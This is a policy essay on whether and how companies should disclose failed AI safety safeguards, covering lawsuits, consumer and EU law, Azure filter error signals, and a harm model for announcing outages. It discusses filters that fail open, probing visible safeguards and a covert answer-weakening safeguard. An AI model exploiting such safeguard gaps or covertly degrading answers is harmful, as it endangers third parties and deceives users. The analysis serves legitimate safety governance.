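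As of January 2026, the court in the Raine case had not decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective or whether it caused the death, Mondaq reported. On 3 February, a California Superior Court judge ordered that the case proceed together with similar ones (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts twelve cases in the group. According to the article, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI released it without adequate safety testing, while OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service, not a product.

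In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a related federal case because the state cases would not resolve all of its claims (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The ruling was about where the case could proceed, not whether OpenAI should have warned anyone. Four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the state group (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

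None of these rulings decides whether a company must tell users that a safeguard has weakened. But plaintiffs can demand internal documents, so the lawsuits could reveal when OpenAI first knew that its safeguard weakened in long conversations.

OpenAI is also disputing a duty to warn about a dangerous user. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have known what the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University planned, and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Warning users about a faulty safeguard is a different duty, so even a clear win for OpenAI would not settle whether it has that one.

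A newer California law, SB 243, regulates crisis responses directly. Since January 2026, it has barred companies from operating a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide-related content, and the protocol must include referrals to crisis services. People injured by a violation can sue. A company that operates the app with a referral it knows is broken may violate this law, although it could argue that it still "maintains" a protocol that has a bug. Either way, the law does not require the company to tell users when the safeguard fails.

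### Advertising a safeguard that is broken

Consumer protection law can apply before anyone is hurt. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

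How the law treats the companion app depends on what the company says on its website after 3 June. If it says "we refer users in crisis to a helpline", the claim is false in long conversations. If it says only "we put your safety first", it may be deceiving users by omission, because it reassures them without disclosing that the crisis response is failing. If it says nothing about safety, its silence is probably not deceptive.

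Silence can still be unfair even when it isn't deceptive. In 1984, the FTC found that International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn farmers adequately that its tractors could spray hot fuel when they opened the tank. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Users can't easily avoid a fault they don't know about, so an undisclosed failure in a crisis response could well meet this test.

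Section 5 is better at stopping false claims than at getting warnings to users. The company could stop misleading new customers by deleting the sentence about the helpline from its website, without telling existing customers about the fault. The FTC could argue that the old claim still misleads existing customers, but it would first have to discover the fault. Users can't sue under section 5.

State officials can bring similar claims under state law. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly alleging that it made unfounded safety claims. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also describe some of its guardrails as easy to circumvent. These cases may show how specific a safety claim must be before a company can be liable for it, although they mostly concern harmful products rather than a known outage.

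Companies may also cite Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. In September 2026, a judge relied on it to dismiss claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe despite scam apps, but let the plaintiffs try again, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. This defence seems weaker for a chatbot company, because the company's own model writes the answers and its own filter has failed.

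### European rules on warning consumers

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires direct warnings even if nobody has been hurt. A manufacturer that has reason to believe its consumer product is dangerous must immediately correct the problem and inform consumers and the authorities. Under Article 35, it must use the contact details it already holds to notify, without undue delay, every affected customer it can identify. If it can't reach everyone directly, it must also publish the warning widely.

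Article 36 requires a written recall notice to carry the heading "Product safety recall". The notice must identify the product, describe the hazard, give instructions, including to stop using the product immediately, and explain what remedy people can get. It must not contain anything that could make the risk seem smaller, such as the words "voluntary", "precautionary" or "in rare situations", or a statement that nobody has reported an accident.

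By that standard, a company could not soften a recall notice by adding that it had found no misuse, a statement Anthropic included in its account of the classifier gap. Anthropic's finding helped readers who wanted to assess the risk, but people skimming a notice may take such a statement as permission to ignore the notice. Dexcom's low complaint rate for its silent alarms could easily have had that effect.

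The regulation defines a recall as getting a product back from consumers, so a company that repairs a chatbot remotely would more likely have to issue a safety warning under Article 35. The list of banned phrases in Article 36 does not formally cover safety warnings.

Second, the regulation covers an "item" supplied to consumers. A talking toy with a built-in chatbot clearly qualifies, but a chatbot on a website may not, because the definition does not mention software and the regulation does not cover services as such. The AI Act's preamble calls the regulation a "safety net" for AI systems related to products, but this helps the toy's owner more than a visitor to the website. EU rules on unfair commercial practices cover services and ban misleading omissions, but like section 5, they mainly protect consumers' choices rather than ensure that consumers receive safety warnings.

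### Liability for software the maker still controls

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and its preamble includes software used through the cloud. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It largely settles in Europe whether software is a product, which American courts are still debating. But the preamble also says that information is not a product, so a company could argue that a harmful chatbot answer is only information.

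Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update under the manufacturer's control. If an update breaks a chatbot's crisis response six months after launch, the company can't escape liability by proving that the response worked on the first day.

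When a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts deciding whether it is defective must also consider any failure to achieve that purpose. A company that sells a separate safety filter to chatbot businesses could therefore be directly liable to an injured user.

The directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property or data. It does not cover discrimination, so a rejected job applicant couldn't use it to claim for a broken bias check. It also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a business.

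The directive does not require companies to send warnings, but fear of liability may encourage them to. The incentive is limited because, according to the preamble, a warning is not enough to make a defective product safe. A company whose app has a broken crisis response would still have good reason to warn users, since fewer injuries mean fewer claims, but a warning would not replace repairing the app or taking it offline.

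### What business customers can expect

A deployer that builds an app on another company's model usually has to rely on its contract for a warning. Article 20 of the AI Act will eventually require providers to tell deployers about some faults, but only in high-risk systems.

Cloud contracts often guarantee that the service will be available a certain share of the time, and EU law requires a company that processes personal data for a client to tell the client about a breach. A filter that fails open may trigger neither obligation, because the service keeps answering and no data leaks. A deployer that wants a warning needs a clause about safeguards. Such a clause could require the provider to email a named contact within four hours if a filter misses more than 1% of traffic, and again when the filter is working properly. A large bank may be able to negotiate that, but a small app developer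 probably has to accept the provider's standard terms.

Providers also publish status pages, which mainly report outages, errors and slow responses. If a filter fails open, letting answers through unchecked, requests still succeed and the page can show no problem. To catch this, a provider would have to measure the share of answers the filter checked and post a notice when that share fell. Even then, the notice would reach only people who look at the page, and a student using a school chatbot may not know which company's model it uses.

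### A machine-readable warning from Azure

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which sells businesses access to OpenAI's models, sends a notice with each affected answer instead. As of April 2026, Microsoft's documentation described these signals:

| What happens | Status code | Reason the answer ended | Filter information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter blocks the user's message | 400, an error | None | Error code "content_filter" |
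| The filter blocks the answer | 200, success | "content_filter" | Varies with the settings |
| The filter checks and passes the answer | 200, success | "stop" or "length" | None, or a rating for each category |
| The filter fails to run | 200, success | "stop" or "length" | Error code "content_filter_error" |

An unfiltered answer looks almost identical to one that passed the filter. The difference is a short error object with the message "The contents are not filtered", and the deployer has to write software to detect it.

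Developers can easily check the wrong field for the error object. The field is named "content_filter_result" in Microsoft's October 2024 documentation and "content_filter_results" in the April 2026 copy. Either the service changed or one of the pages had a typo. A program that checked the wrong field would find no error and treat every unfiltered answer as safe.

A more reliable program would require evidence that the filter ran. Azure can return a severity rating for each category of harmful content, such as self-harm or violence. If the deployer's software blocks any answer that lacks those ratings, a renamed field will make the app stop working, and someone will notice.

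Suppose a university runs a wellbeing chatbot on Azure. On a normal day, 5 of its 10,000 answers carry the error because the filter took too long. One morning, 600 of the first 1,000 answers do. To protect students, the university's software has to check each answer before displaying it. If the filter did not run, the software can send the answer through a second filter or replace it with a fixed message that includes a crisis line. This takes extra care if the app displays answers as the model writes them, because a student may read half an answer before the software finds the error.

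The software also has to count the errors and alert a member of staff when they rise far above five a day. That person can then suspend the chatbot or tell students that its protections are not working. The university should test the whole arrangement by inserting a false error, since its own check could fail open too.

If the software only records the errors in a log, nobody is safer, and the university may be in a worse legal position. An injured student could use the log to help show that the university knew, or should have known, about the risk. Microsoft could respond that it had warned its customer. In *Webb v. Special Electric*, a 2016 asbestos case, California's Supreme Court said a supplier can sometimes rely on a business buyer to pass on a warning, if the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to do so. Courts have not yet decided whether that reliance is reasonable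 when the warning is an error field that many programmers may never check.

The error may also not appear if the service never calls the filter. In December 2025, a customer asked on Microsoft Learn, a support site, why filters that worked in direct tests never triggered when the customer used the same model through an AI agent. Someone replied that other users had described similar problems and that Microsoft was investigating, and suggested adding a separate filter until Microsoft fixed the problem if filtering was essential.

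## When does announcing a broken safeguard make people less safe?

Announcing that a chatbot's filter is off warns the people who rely on it, but it also alerts anyone who wants to misuse the chatbot that the filter won't stop them. This is the main objection to announcing a fault before repairing it, and it matters most for safeguards that protect third parties.

Suppose a company posts on Monday that its bioweapons classifier will be down until Thursday. Normally, someone who wants help with a weapon doesn't know which requests the classifier will catch, and each failed attempt risks a ban or more serious consequences. After reading the notice, they know it will catch none of them until Thursday. Thousands of people could try the chatbot within minutes, from anywhere. Repairing the classifier on Thursday won't help if someone got a dangerous answer on Tuesday and saved it. The people an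 attack might kill can't use the notice to protect themselves.

Some rules already account for the risk that announcing a broken safeguard makes people less safe. Anthropic's policy lets the company redact details that someone could exploit, and California exempts SB 53 reports from its public records law.

### Would silence keep attackers from finding out?

Announcing a broken safeguard helps attackers only if they don't already know about it. About 50,000 people used the platforms where Anthropic's biological classifiers were off, and any of them could have noticed by asking a question that the classifiers should have blocked. But outsiders would have learned from a public notice in 2025 that a job with one of Anthropic's vendors gave access to a model without those classifiers.

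Evidence from software suggests that attackers often don't know a flaw exists. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret software flaws and their exploits. They estimated that outsiders had found and disclosed only about 5.7% of such flaws after a year. The estimate excludes flaws that outsiders found but kept secret. But a missing classifier is probably much easier to find than an obscure programming error, because a user only has to ask a forbidden question and get an answer.

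Secrecy can also remove the pressure to repair a fault. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several worrying bugs in the programming language PHP in 2024, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of maintainers knew about one bug for two years before the public did. By 2026, researchers using AI had built working attacks. Publicity in 2024 might have led to an earlier repair or encouraged someone else to build the attacks first.

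Staying silent also keeps people from protecting themselves. Owners of Dexcom's glucose receivers knew to test their speakers only because the company told them about the fault. This argument for public disclosure is weak for a bioweapons classifier. The businesses that deploy the model could add a second filter, but the AI developer can tell them about the fault privately.

### Comparing the harms

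A company should announce a fault before the fix if the harm that users avoid by acting on the notice exceeds the added harm from extra attempts to exploit the fault during the time left to repair it. Each side is a simple product:

- Harm avoided = *T* × *v* × *s*
- Harm added = *T* × *n* × *p* × *h*

*T* is the number of days until the repair. *v* is the harm per day the fault would cause without a notice, and *s* is the share of that harm people would avoid by acting on a notice. *n* is the number of extra attempts per day the notice would prompt, *p* is the chance that an attempt causes harm that a working safeguard would have prevented, and *h* is the size of that harm.

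The numbers below are illustrative. Nobody has measured most of these quantities for AI.

| Quantity | Crisis response in a companion app | Bioweapons classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Days left to repair (*T*) | 10 | 10 |
| Expected harm per day without a notice (*v*) | 0.2 serious injuries | 0.001 deaths |
| Share that a notice prevents (*s*) | 10% | 1% |
| **Harm avoided** | **0.2 injuries** | **0.0001 deaths** |
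| Extra attempts per day (*n*) | 10 | 3 |
| Chance that an attempt causes harm (*p*) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Harm if it does (*h*) | 1 injury | 10,000 deaths |
| **Harm added** | **0.005 injuries** | **0.03 deaths** |

In the companion app, the notice prevents one injury for every five such outages. The extra attempts come from people who use the outage to get information for hurting someone else, and they cause one injury for every 200 outages. The company should therefore announce the fault. Announcing it would be wrong only if the notice prevented fewer than 0.25% of the injuries, and a notice that includes a crisis line's number could plausibly prevent more.

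For the bioweapons classifier, the public notice adds 300 times as much expected harm as it prevents. Its only benefit is that a few deployers who missed the company's private message might see the public one and add a filter. The notice would prevent more harm than it adds only if it prompted fewer than one extra attempt in 100 days.

The exact ratios are not meaningful, but both answers would stay the same even if the inputs were off by a lot. For a safeguard with mixed effects, such as a filter on questions about lethal doses, the harms and benefits of an announcement could easily be about equal. In that case, the company might do better to change what the notice says than to argue about whether to publish it. For example, "Our crisis support isn't working properly, so please call this number" directs a user in despair to help without mentioning the dose filter.

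### How repair time changes the answer

*T* appears on both sides, so if everything else stayed constant, a longer repair would raise the stakes without changing which side is larger. In practice, the other quantities depend on time.

Users need time to see a notice. If most people open the companion app once a day and the repair will take an hour, few of them will see the notice before the fault is fixed, so the company should repair the fault first and then explain it. If the repair will take two weeks, nearly every regular user can see the notice on the first day and act on it for the remaining thirteen days.

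The risk of announcing an outage depends partly on how long attackers need to exploit it. Someone who learns about a two-day outage gains little if a biological weapon would take weeks of help from a model, as Anthropic says, but two days may be plenty if one good answer could be enough, as thezvi says.

A public notice can also lead a company to repair a safeguard sooner. Suppose people who find a gap on their own make one serious attempt a day to exploit it, and a notice raises that to four. If the company would take 100 days to fix the gap without a notice, there would be 100 attempts. If the notice cuts the repair to 20 days, there would be 80, so the notice helps. But if the repair would take 10 days with or without a notice, the notice raises the total from 10 attempts to 40.

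With these numbers, publicity is worthwhile only if it makes the repair more than four times as fast. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues found that disclosure made vendors of ordinary software nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Here, an effect of that size would cut the repair time from 100 days to about 40 and allow about 160 attempts. Pressure to repair a fault can also come from a regulator. If a regulator learned of the gap privately and required a fix within 20 days, the total would be limited to 20 attempts.

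A company can also avoid the problem by shutting off the affected model or feature until the repair is ready. Anthropic's Fable 5 model returned around the start of July 2026 after a suspension. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reports that the model's new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts to use the bypass that had prompted US export controls. People can't exploit an announced weakness in a model they can't access. But legitimate users also lose access, and closing a crisis service could itself be dangerous.

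Once a safeguard is fully repaired, the safety objection to announcing the failure is much weaker. It can't explain why the public waited four months to hear about Anthropic's repaired classifier gap, unless the company needed the time to look for similar gaps elsewhere.

### How software security handles the delay

Security researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a fix, and they publish the fix and a description of the flaw at the same time. An embargo is an agreement among everyone who knows about the flaw to keep it secret until a set date. Large users or suppliers may learn about the flaw under the embargo so they can prepare.

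A disclosure deadline keeps a software maker from using secrecy to postpone a repair forever. Project Zero, Google's security research team, normally gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. In July 2025 the team also began a trial in which it announces, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but no technical details. This works because a product such as a phone's operating system has millions of lines of code, so an attacker learns little from hearing that it has a flaw somewhere. But an announcement that an AI model's bioweapons classifier is off would be useful to an attacker even without technical details.

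*Before We Knew It* (2012), by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, suggests that attacks increase after disclosure. They used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the public knew about them. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. The early attackers had probably chosen a few targets carefully, while the later ones attacked anything they could find.

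In an earlier study, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang used decoy computers that recorded attempted break-ins. They found that attacks spiked after a fix for a previously secret flaw was released, then gradually declined. A fix reveals the flaw, which attackers can then exploit against anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

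When an AI company repairs a classifier on its own servers, every user gets the repair at once, so publishing the details afterwards doesn't expose customers who are slow to update. The spike in attacks after a software fix is therefore a poor reason to stay silent about a repaired AI safeguard. It justifies more caution about models that people download and run themselves, because the developer can't repair those copies.

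### When word of the PHP flaws leaked

The 2026 attacks on PHP showed what can happen when an embargo fails. PHP runs about 70% of websites, and two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, let an outsider run commands on a web server without logging in. The researchers had reported the flaws privately, and everyone was supposed to wait until Thursday 22 October to disclose them.

News of the flaws in PHP leaked on Tuesday. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes an anonymous forum post that soon disappeared, though screenshots of it had already reached social media. The security firm watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP's maintainers released the fix on Wednesday, a day early.

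At least one attacker seems to have known before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, and InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon saw exploitation four days before the fix. The decoy servers in OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) received their first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix, on the day of the leak. Arghire reports that mass activity began shortly after the fix came out. This fits the older studies, in which a few attackers knew early and many more acted after the news came out.

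The leak also spread bad advice. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details people needed to act. People kept recommending one setting as the remedy, while nobody mentioned the real stopgap. InfoQ reports that on the day of the release, operators were still working out whether they ran PHP at all and how to tell whether the fix had worked. A planned notice could have answered those questions. An AI company that wants to keep a fault quiet until it is repaired should therefore have a notice ready in case word gets out.

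Whittaker describes the feared wave of mass break-ins as largely averted, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported much the same in late October. However, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes real damage by a suspected China-linked attacker, who took over 25 servers.

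This doesn't show that the leak was harmless. The fix came out within about a day, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes mass patching worldwide. A leak three months before the fix could have done much more harm.

### Europe's Cyber Resilience Act

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives makers 24 hours from learning of the event to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller report, followed by a final report. For a flaw, the final report is due within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available. For an incident, it is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide.

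Suppose a company that makes home routers learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 5 October that attackers are exploiting a flaw in them. Its early warning is due by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and its full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. Its final report is due within 14 days of releasing a fix, so if it releases one on 20 October, the report is due by 3 November. If it never produces a fix, the 14-day period for the final report does not start.

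The reports go to a national computer security response team and usually, at the same time, to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under Article 14 of the Act, the maker must also inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, and tell them how they can reduce the danger. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this notice, but if the maker takes too long, the response team can inform users itself.

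PHP's maintainers probably had no such duty in October. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* lists manufacturers as the reporting system's current users, with organisations that look after open-source software to follow "once applicable".

The Act is also a poor fit for a broken AI safeguard. A company does not have to report a flaw until it has reliable evidence that someone malicious has exploited it. Anthropic found no misuse of its classifier gap, so the gap would not have qualified. It is unclear whether a missing content filter counts as a security flaw under the Act, or whether a chatbot on a website is a covered product. The Act's order of disclosure, in which companies tell officials within a day and can describe the flaw publicly later, transfers more easily.

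### The price of a visible safeguard

Publicizing a safeguard can do harm even when the safeguard is working. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard against people using it to build advanced AI models. When the safeguard detected such a request, it weakened the model's answer without notifying the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, a safety document. It expected the measure to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

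Researchers objected within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the hidden safeguard "secret sabotage". A researcher who received a weakened answer had no reason to check it or try another model. The next day, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go openly to an older model, Opus 4.8, and businesses using the newer model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal.

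Anthropic gave its explanation in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," Anthropic wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said that invisible safeguards can target a narrower set of requests and produce very few false positives (harmless requests that the safeguard blocks). A user who sees every refusal can learn where the boundary is, so the company has to block more requests around it. A spokesperson told Goldman to expect more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers, but didn't say how many.

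Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), revised on 11 June, confirms that the company prioritized robustness and coverage for Fable's new classifiers in general to launch sooner, and planned to make detection more precise later.

A different safeguard on the same model suggests that the burden on users can fall. Fable 5's biology filter was visible from the start, and Anthropic launched it with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that an update reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% in testing. The two cases aren't fully comparable, since the biology filter was broad mainly because misuse could be catastrophic.

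Anthropic's argument is plausible, though the company had an incentive to make it because it was explaining an unpopular decision. But the argument was about telling users that a safeguard had acted on their request. Announcing that a safeguard has failed is riskier, because an attacker doesn't have to probe for the boundary. The reversal is still useful evidence of the value of disclosure, because Anthropic decided that users' right to know was worth some lost precision, even for a safeguard that affected three requests in 10,000.

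### Will people stop reading the warnings?

If warnings rarely require any action, people may learn to ignore them. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence of this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher.

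People don't ignore all warnings, though. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in *Alice in Warningland* (2013). Users clicked past fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and fraudulent sites. In Chrome, they clicked past 70% of the warnings about a site's security certificate, compared with 33% in Firefox. Chrome and Firefox users may have differed, but the gap suggests that a warning's design matters as well as how often people see it.

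Lowering *s* accounts for fatigue in the comparison. If a companion app announces every brief fault and its users' response rate drops from 10% to 5%, the next serious notice will prevent 0.1 injuries instead of 0.2. An app should therefore interrupt users only when they can act on the notice, and record minor faults where researchers and regulators can find them.

It is hard to tell afterwards whether a warning was excessive, because a warning that leads people to protect themselves can then look unnecessary. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether security professionals overreacted to the PHP flaws. That is a fair question given the small number of known victims, though the warnings may have helped keep that number small.

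### Who should decide on a delay?

The company knows the fault best and can estimate the repair time, but it also benefits from silence. A company that wants to avoid embarrassment can nearly always justify saying nothing by arguing that attackers might read the announcement.

An embargo leaves the decision about when to disclose to a group, but any member can end it. Chainguard, a software supplier, shipped PHP fixes before the embargo lifted. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that the reports don't withstand scrutiny and that Chainguard was wrong to ship early. Nobody in the group had the authority to settle whether it should. The early fixes protected Chainguard's customers, but they could also have shown attackers where to look while everyone else was waiting.

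Some laws let officials decide whether security risks justify a delay. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a response team can delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries, but only in exceptional circumstances and on justified security grounds. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material. The company can wait longer on security grounds only if the US Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days, and extensions normally cannot bring the total above 120 days.

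For safeguards that protect third parties, the securities model works better than letting the company decide whether to delay disclosure, because an official with no stake in the company's reputation has to agree that the danger is real. But the official needs enough expertise to question the company's estimates, and a government file of unrepaired AI safeguards would be a valuable target for spies. Each delay also needs to expire on a set date unless the official renews it. Otherwise, a notice could stay unpublished for months simply because nobody reviewed it.

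## What would a graded disclosure duty for AI safeguards look like?

A graded disclosure duty would require companies to warn more people, and sooner, about more dangerous faults, and would let them record trivial ones without issuing a warning. None of the main AI proposals sets out such a duty in full for failed safeguards, but together they include many of its elements. Medical recall classes provide others, although they fit AI badly in several respects.

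### What the proposals would require

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's standard form for reporting AI problems. The form covers hazards as well as incidents. A hazard includes any malfunction that "could plausibly lead to" harm to people, rights, infrastructure, property or the environment, so a chatbot whose crisis response has stopped working would qualify before anyone was hurt. The person reporting chooses a severity level: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident or disaster. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, a summary by the trade association techUK. A disabled bioweapons classifier seems to fit this definition.

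Anyone may fill in the OECD's form, but no one has to, and there is no deadline. Only seven of the 29 fields are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, supporting material, the severity, the type of harm and some details about who is reporting. The date of the problem and the names of the system and its developer are optional. That makes sense for members of the public, who may not know these details, but a company does, and a regulator needs the date to check whether the company met a deadline.

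Wei and Heim compare designs for a reporting system without recommending one over the others. They think a legal duty may suit severe incidents, and they find a consensus against punishing people for reporting their own near misses. They add that outsiders such as red-teamers may be the only people able to discover some hazards, and may need a separate way to report them.

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues propose such a channel in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Outside researchers would use a standard form to report flaws to a developer, which would promise not to take legal action against those who test in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to other companies with the same flaw. Testers could report a flaw that had not hurt anyone, such as a classifier that was off. But the developer would have no duty to report faults that its own staff found.

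Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, focus on what investigators need to know after an AI agent causes harm. They list what a report should contain and which records companies should keep, but don't propose a deadline. They say their method also works for hazards.

Sidhu and colleagues found in July 2026 that mature high-risk industries routinely look for near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They offer monitoring guidelines and a reporting template, but leave open whether events that cause no harm should count as incidents.

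The pending FRONTIER Act comes closest to a legal duty to report a failed safeguard, because a licensed verifier who found that an earlier assurance no longer held would have to tell the government within seven days. The U.S. House text would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk and tie the restriction to specified safeguards. An order could therefore ban a model's use whenever a particular classifier was off.

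*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines five principles for possible federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Incident reporting is not one of the five, though rules on risk assessments or audits could include it. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a company with access like an employee's, might notice a broken classifier without waiting for a report.

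On 30 November 2026, the day that essay appeared, British prime minister Andy Burnham said Britain would seek an international "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, but governments have yet to negotiate what that disclosure would mean.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How fast | Does a broken safeguard with no known harm count? |
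|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD form (Perset and colleagues) | An incident or hazard | Whichever body adopts the form | No deadline | Yes, as a hazard, but reporting is optional unless a country requires it |
| Wei and Heim | Severe harm, perhaps by law; near misses and hazards, usually by choice | A regulator or another government body | Soon after discovery for severe incidents, with details later | Yes, probably through a voluntary channel |
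| Longpre and colleagues | An outsider finds a flaw | The developer, then other affected companies | No legal deadline | Yes, if an outsider finds it |
| Ezell and colleagues | An AI agent causes harm | Incident investigators | No deadline | Investigators could use the method, but there is no duty to report |
| FRONTIER Act | One of four kinds of critical incident, or a verifier's finding that an earlier assurance no longer holds | US Commerce Department | 72 hours for incidents, 7 days for the verifier | Only if the verifier makes that finding |
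| Amodei's outline | No separate trigger among the five principles | Not specified | Not specified | Not addressed by name |
| Manchester Compact | "Risks and incidents", not yet defined | To be negotiated | To be negotiated | Unclear |

Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that AI legislation in the US has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January. States may act sooner. Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California carries out its own law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

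### Grading three faults like medical recalls

The FDA puts a recall in Class I if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm, Class II if that probability is remote or the harm is reversible, and Class III if harm is unlikely. To apply these classes to an AI safeguard, someone has to estimate how many people could have encountered the fault, how likely each encounter was to cause harm, and what the remaining safeguards would have stopped.

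When Anthropic found its eleven-month classifier gap, it could count the roughly 50,000 people with access to the contractor platforms, but not how many of them wanted to build a biological weapon. Suppose one contractor in a million did, and unfiltered answers would have let 1% of such people carry out an attack they otherwise couldn't have. The chance of an attack would be 50,000 × 0.000001 × 0.01, or one in 2,000, which officials would probably call remote.

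The companion app that stops offering a crisis line after 20 messages is an example of a failing crisis response. If OpenAI's rate applied to the app's million weekly users, about 1,500 of them would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. If 10% of those 1,500 went past 20 messages and the fault lasted four weeks, about 600 conversations would lack a referral they should have had.

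Finally, suppose a homework chatbot's violence filter fails for 20 minutes and lets through all 6,000 messages that students send. The filter normally blocks one message in 1,000, so about six messages that it would normally have blocked reach the model.

The table shows how the class changes with the missing facts.

| Fault | Assumption | Chance of at least one serious harm | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
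| Classifier gap | One contractor in a million is malicious | 0.05% | II |
| Classifier gap | One contractor in 10,000 is malicious | About 5% | I or II |
| Classifier gap | One in 10,000 is malicious, but the model's own refusals stop nine in ten of them | About 0.5% | II |
| Crisis response | A missing referral leads to serious injury once in 1,000 conversations | About 45% | I |
| Crisis response | It does so once in 100,000 conversations | About 0.6% | II |
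| Filter outage | Logs show that the model refused five requests and answered the sixth with a gory story | Close to zero | III |
| Filter outage | The outage also stopped the logs | Unknown | II, as a precaution |

Nobody has measured most of these probabilities, and estimates of any one of them could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. The company can classify the homework chatbot case in an afternoon by running the repaired filter over the logs and reading the six messages it flags. It may never be able to classify the crisis response case, because nobody knows how often a missing referral changes what a person does.

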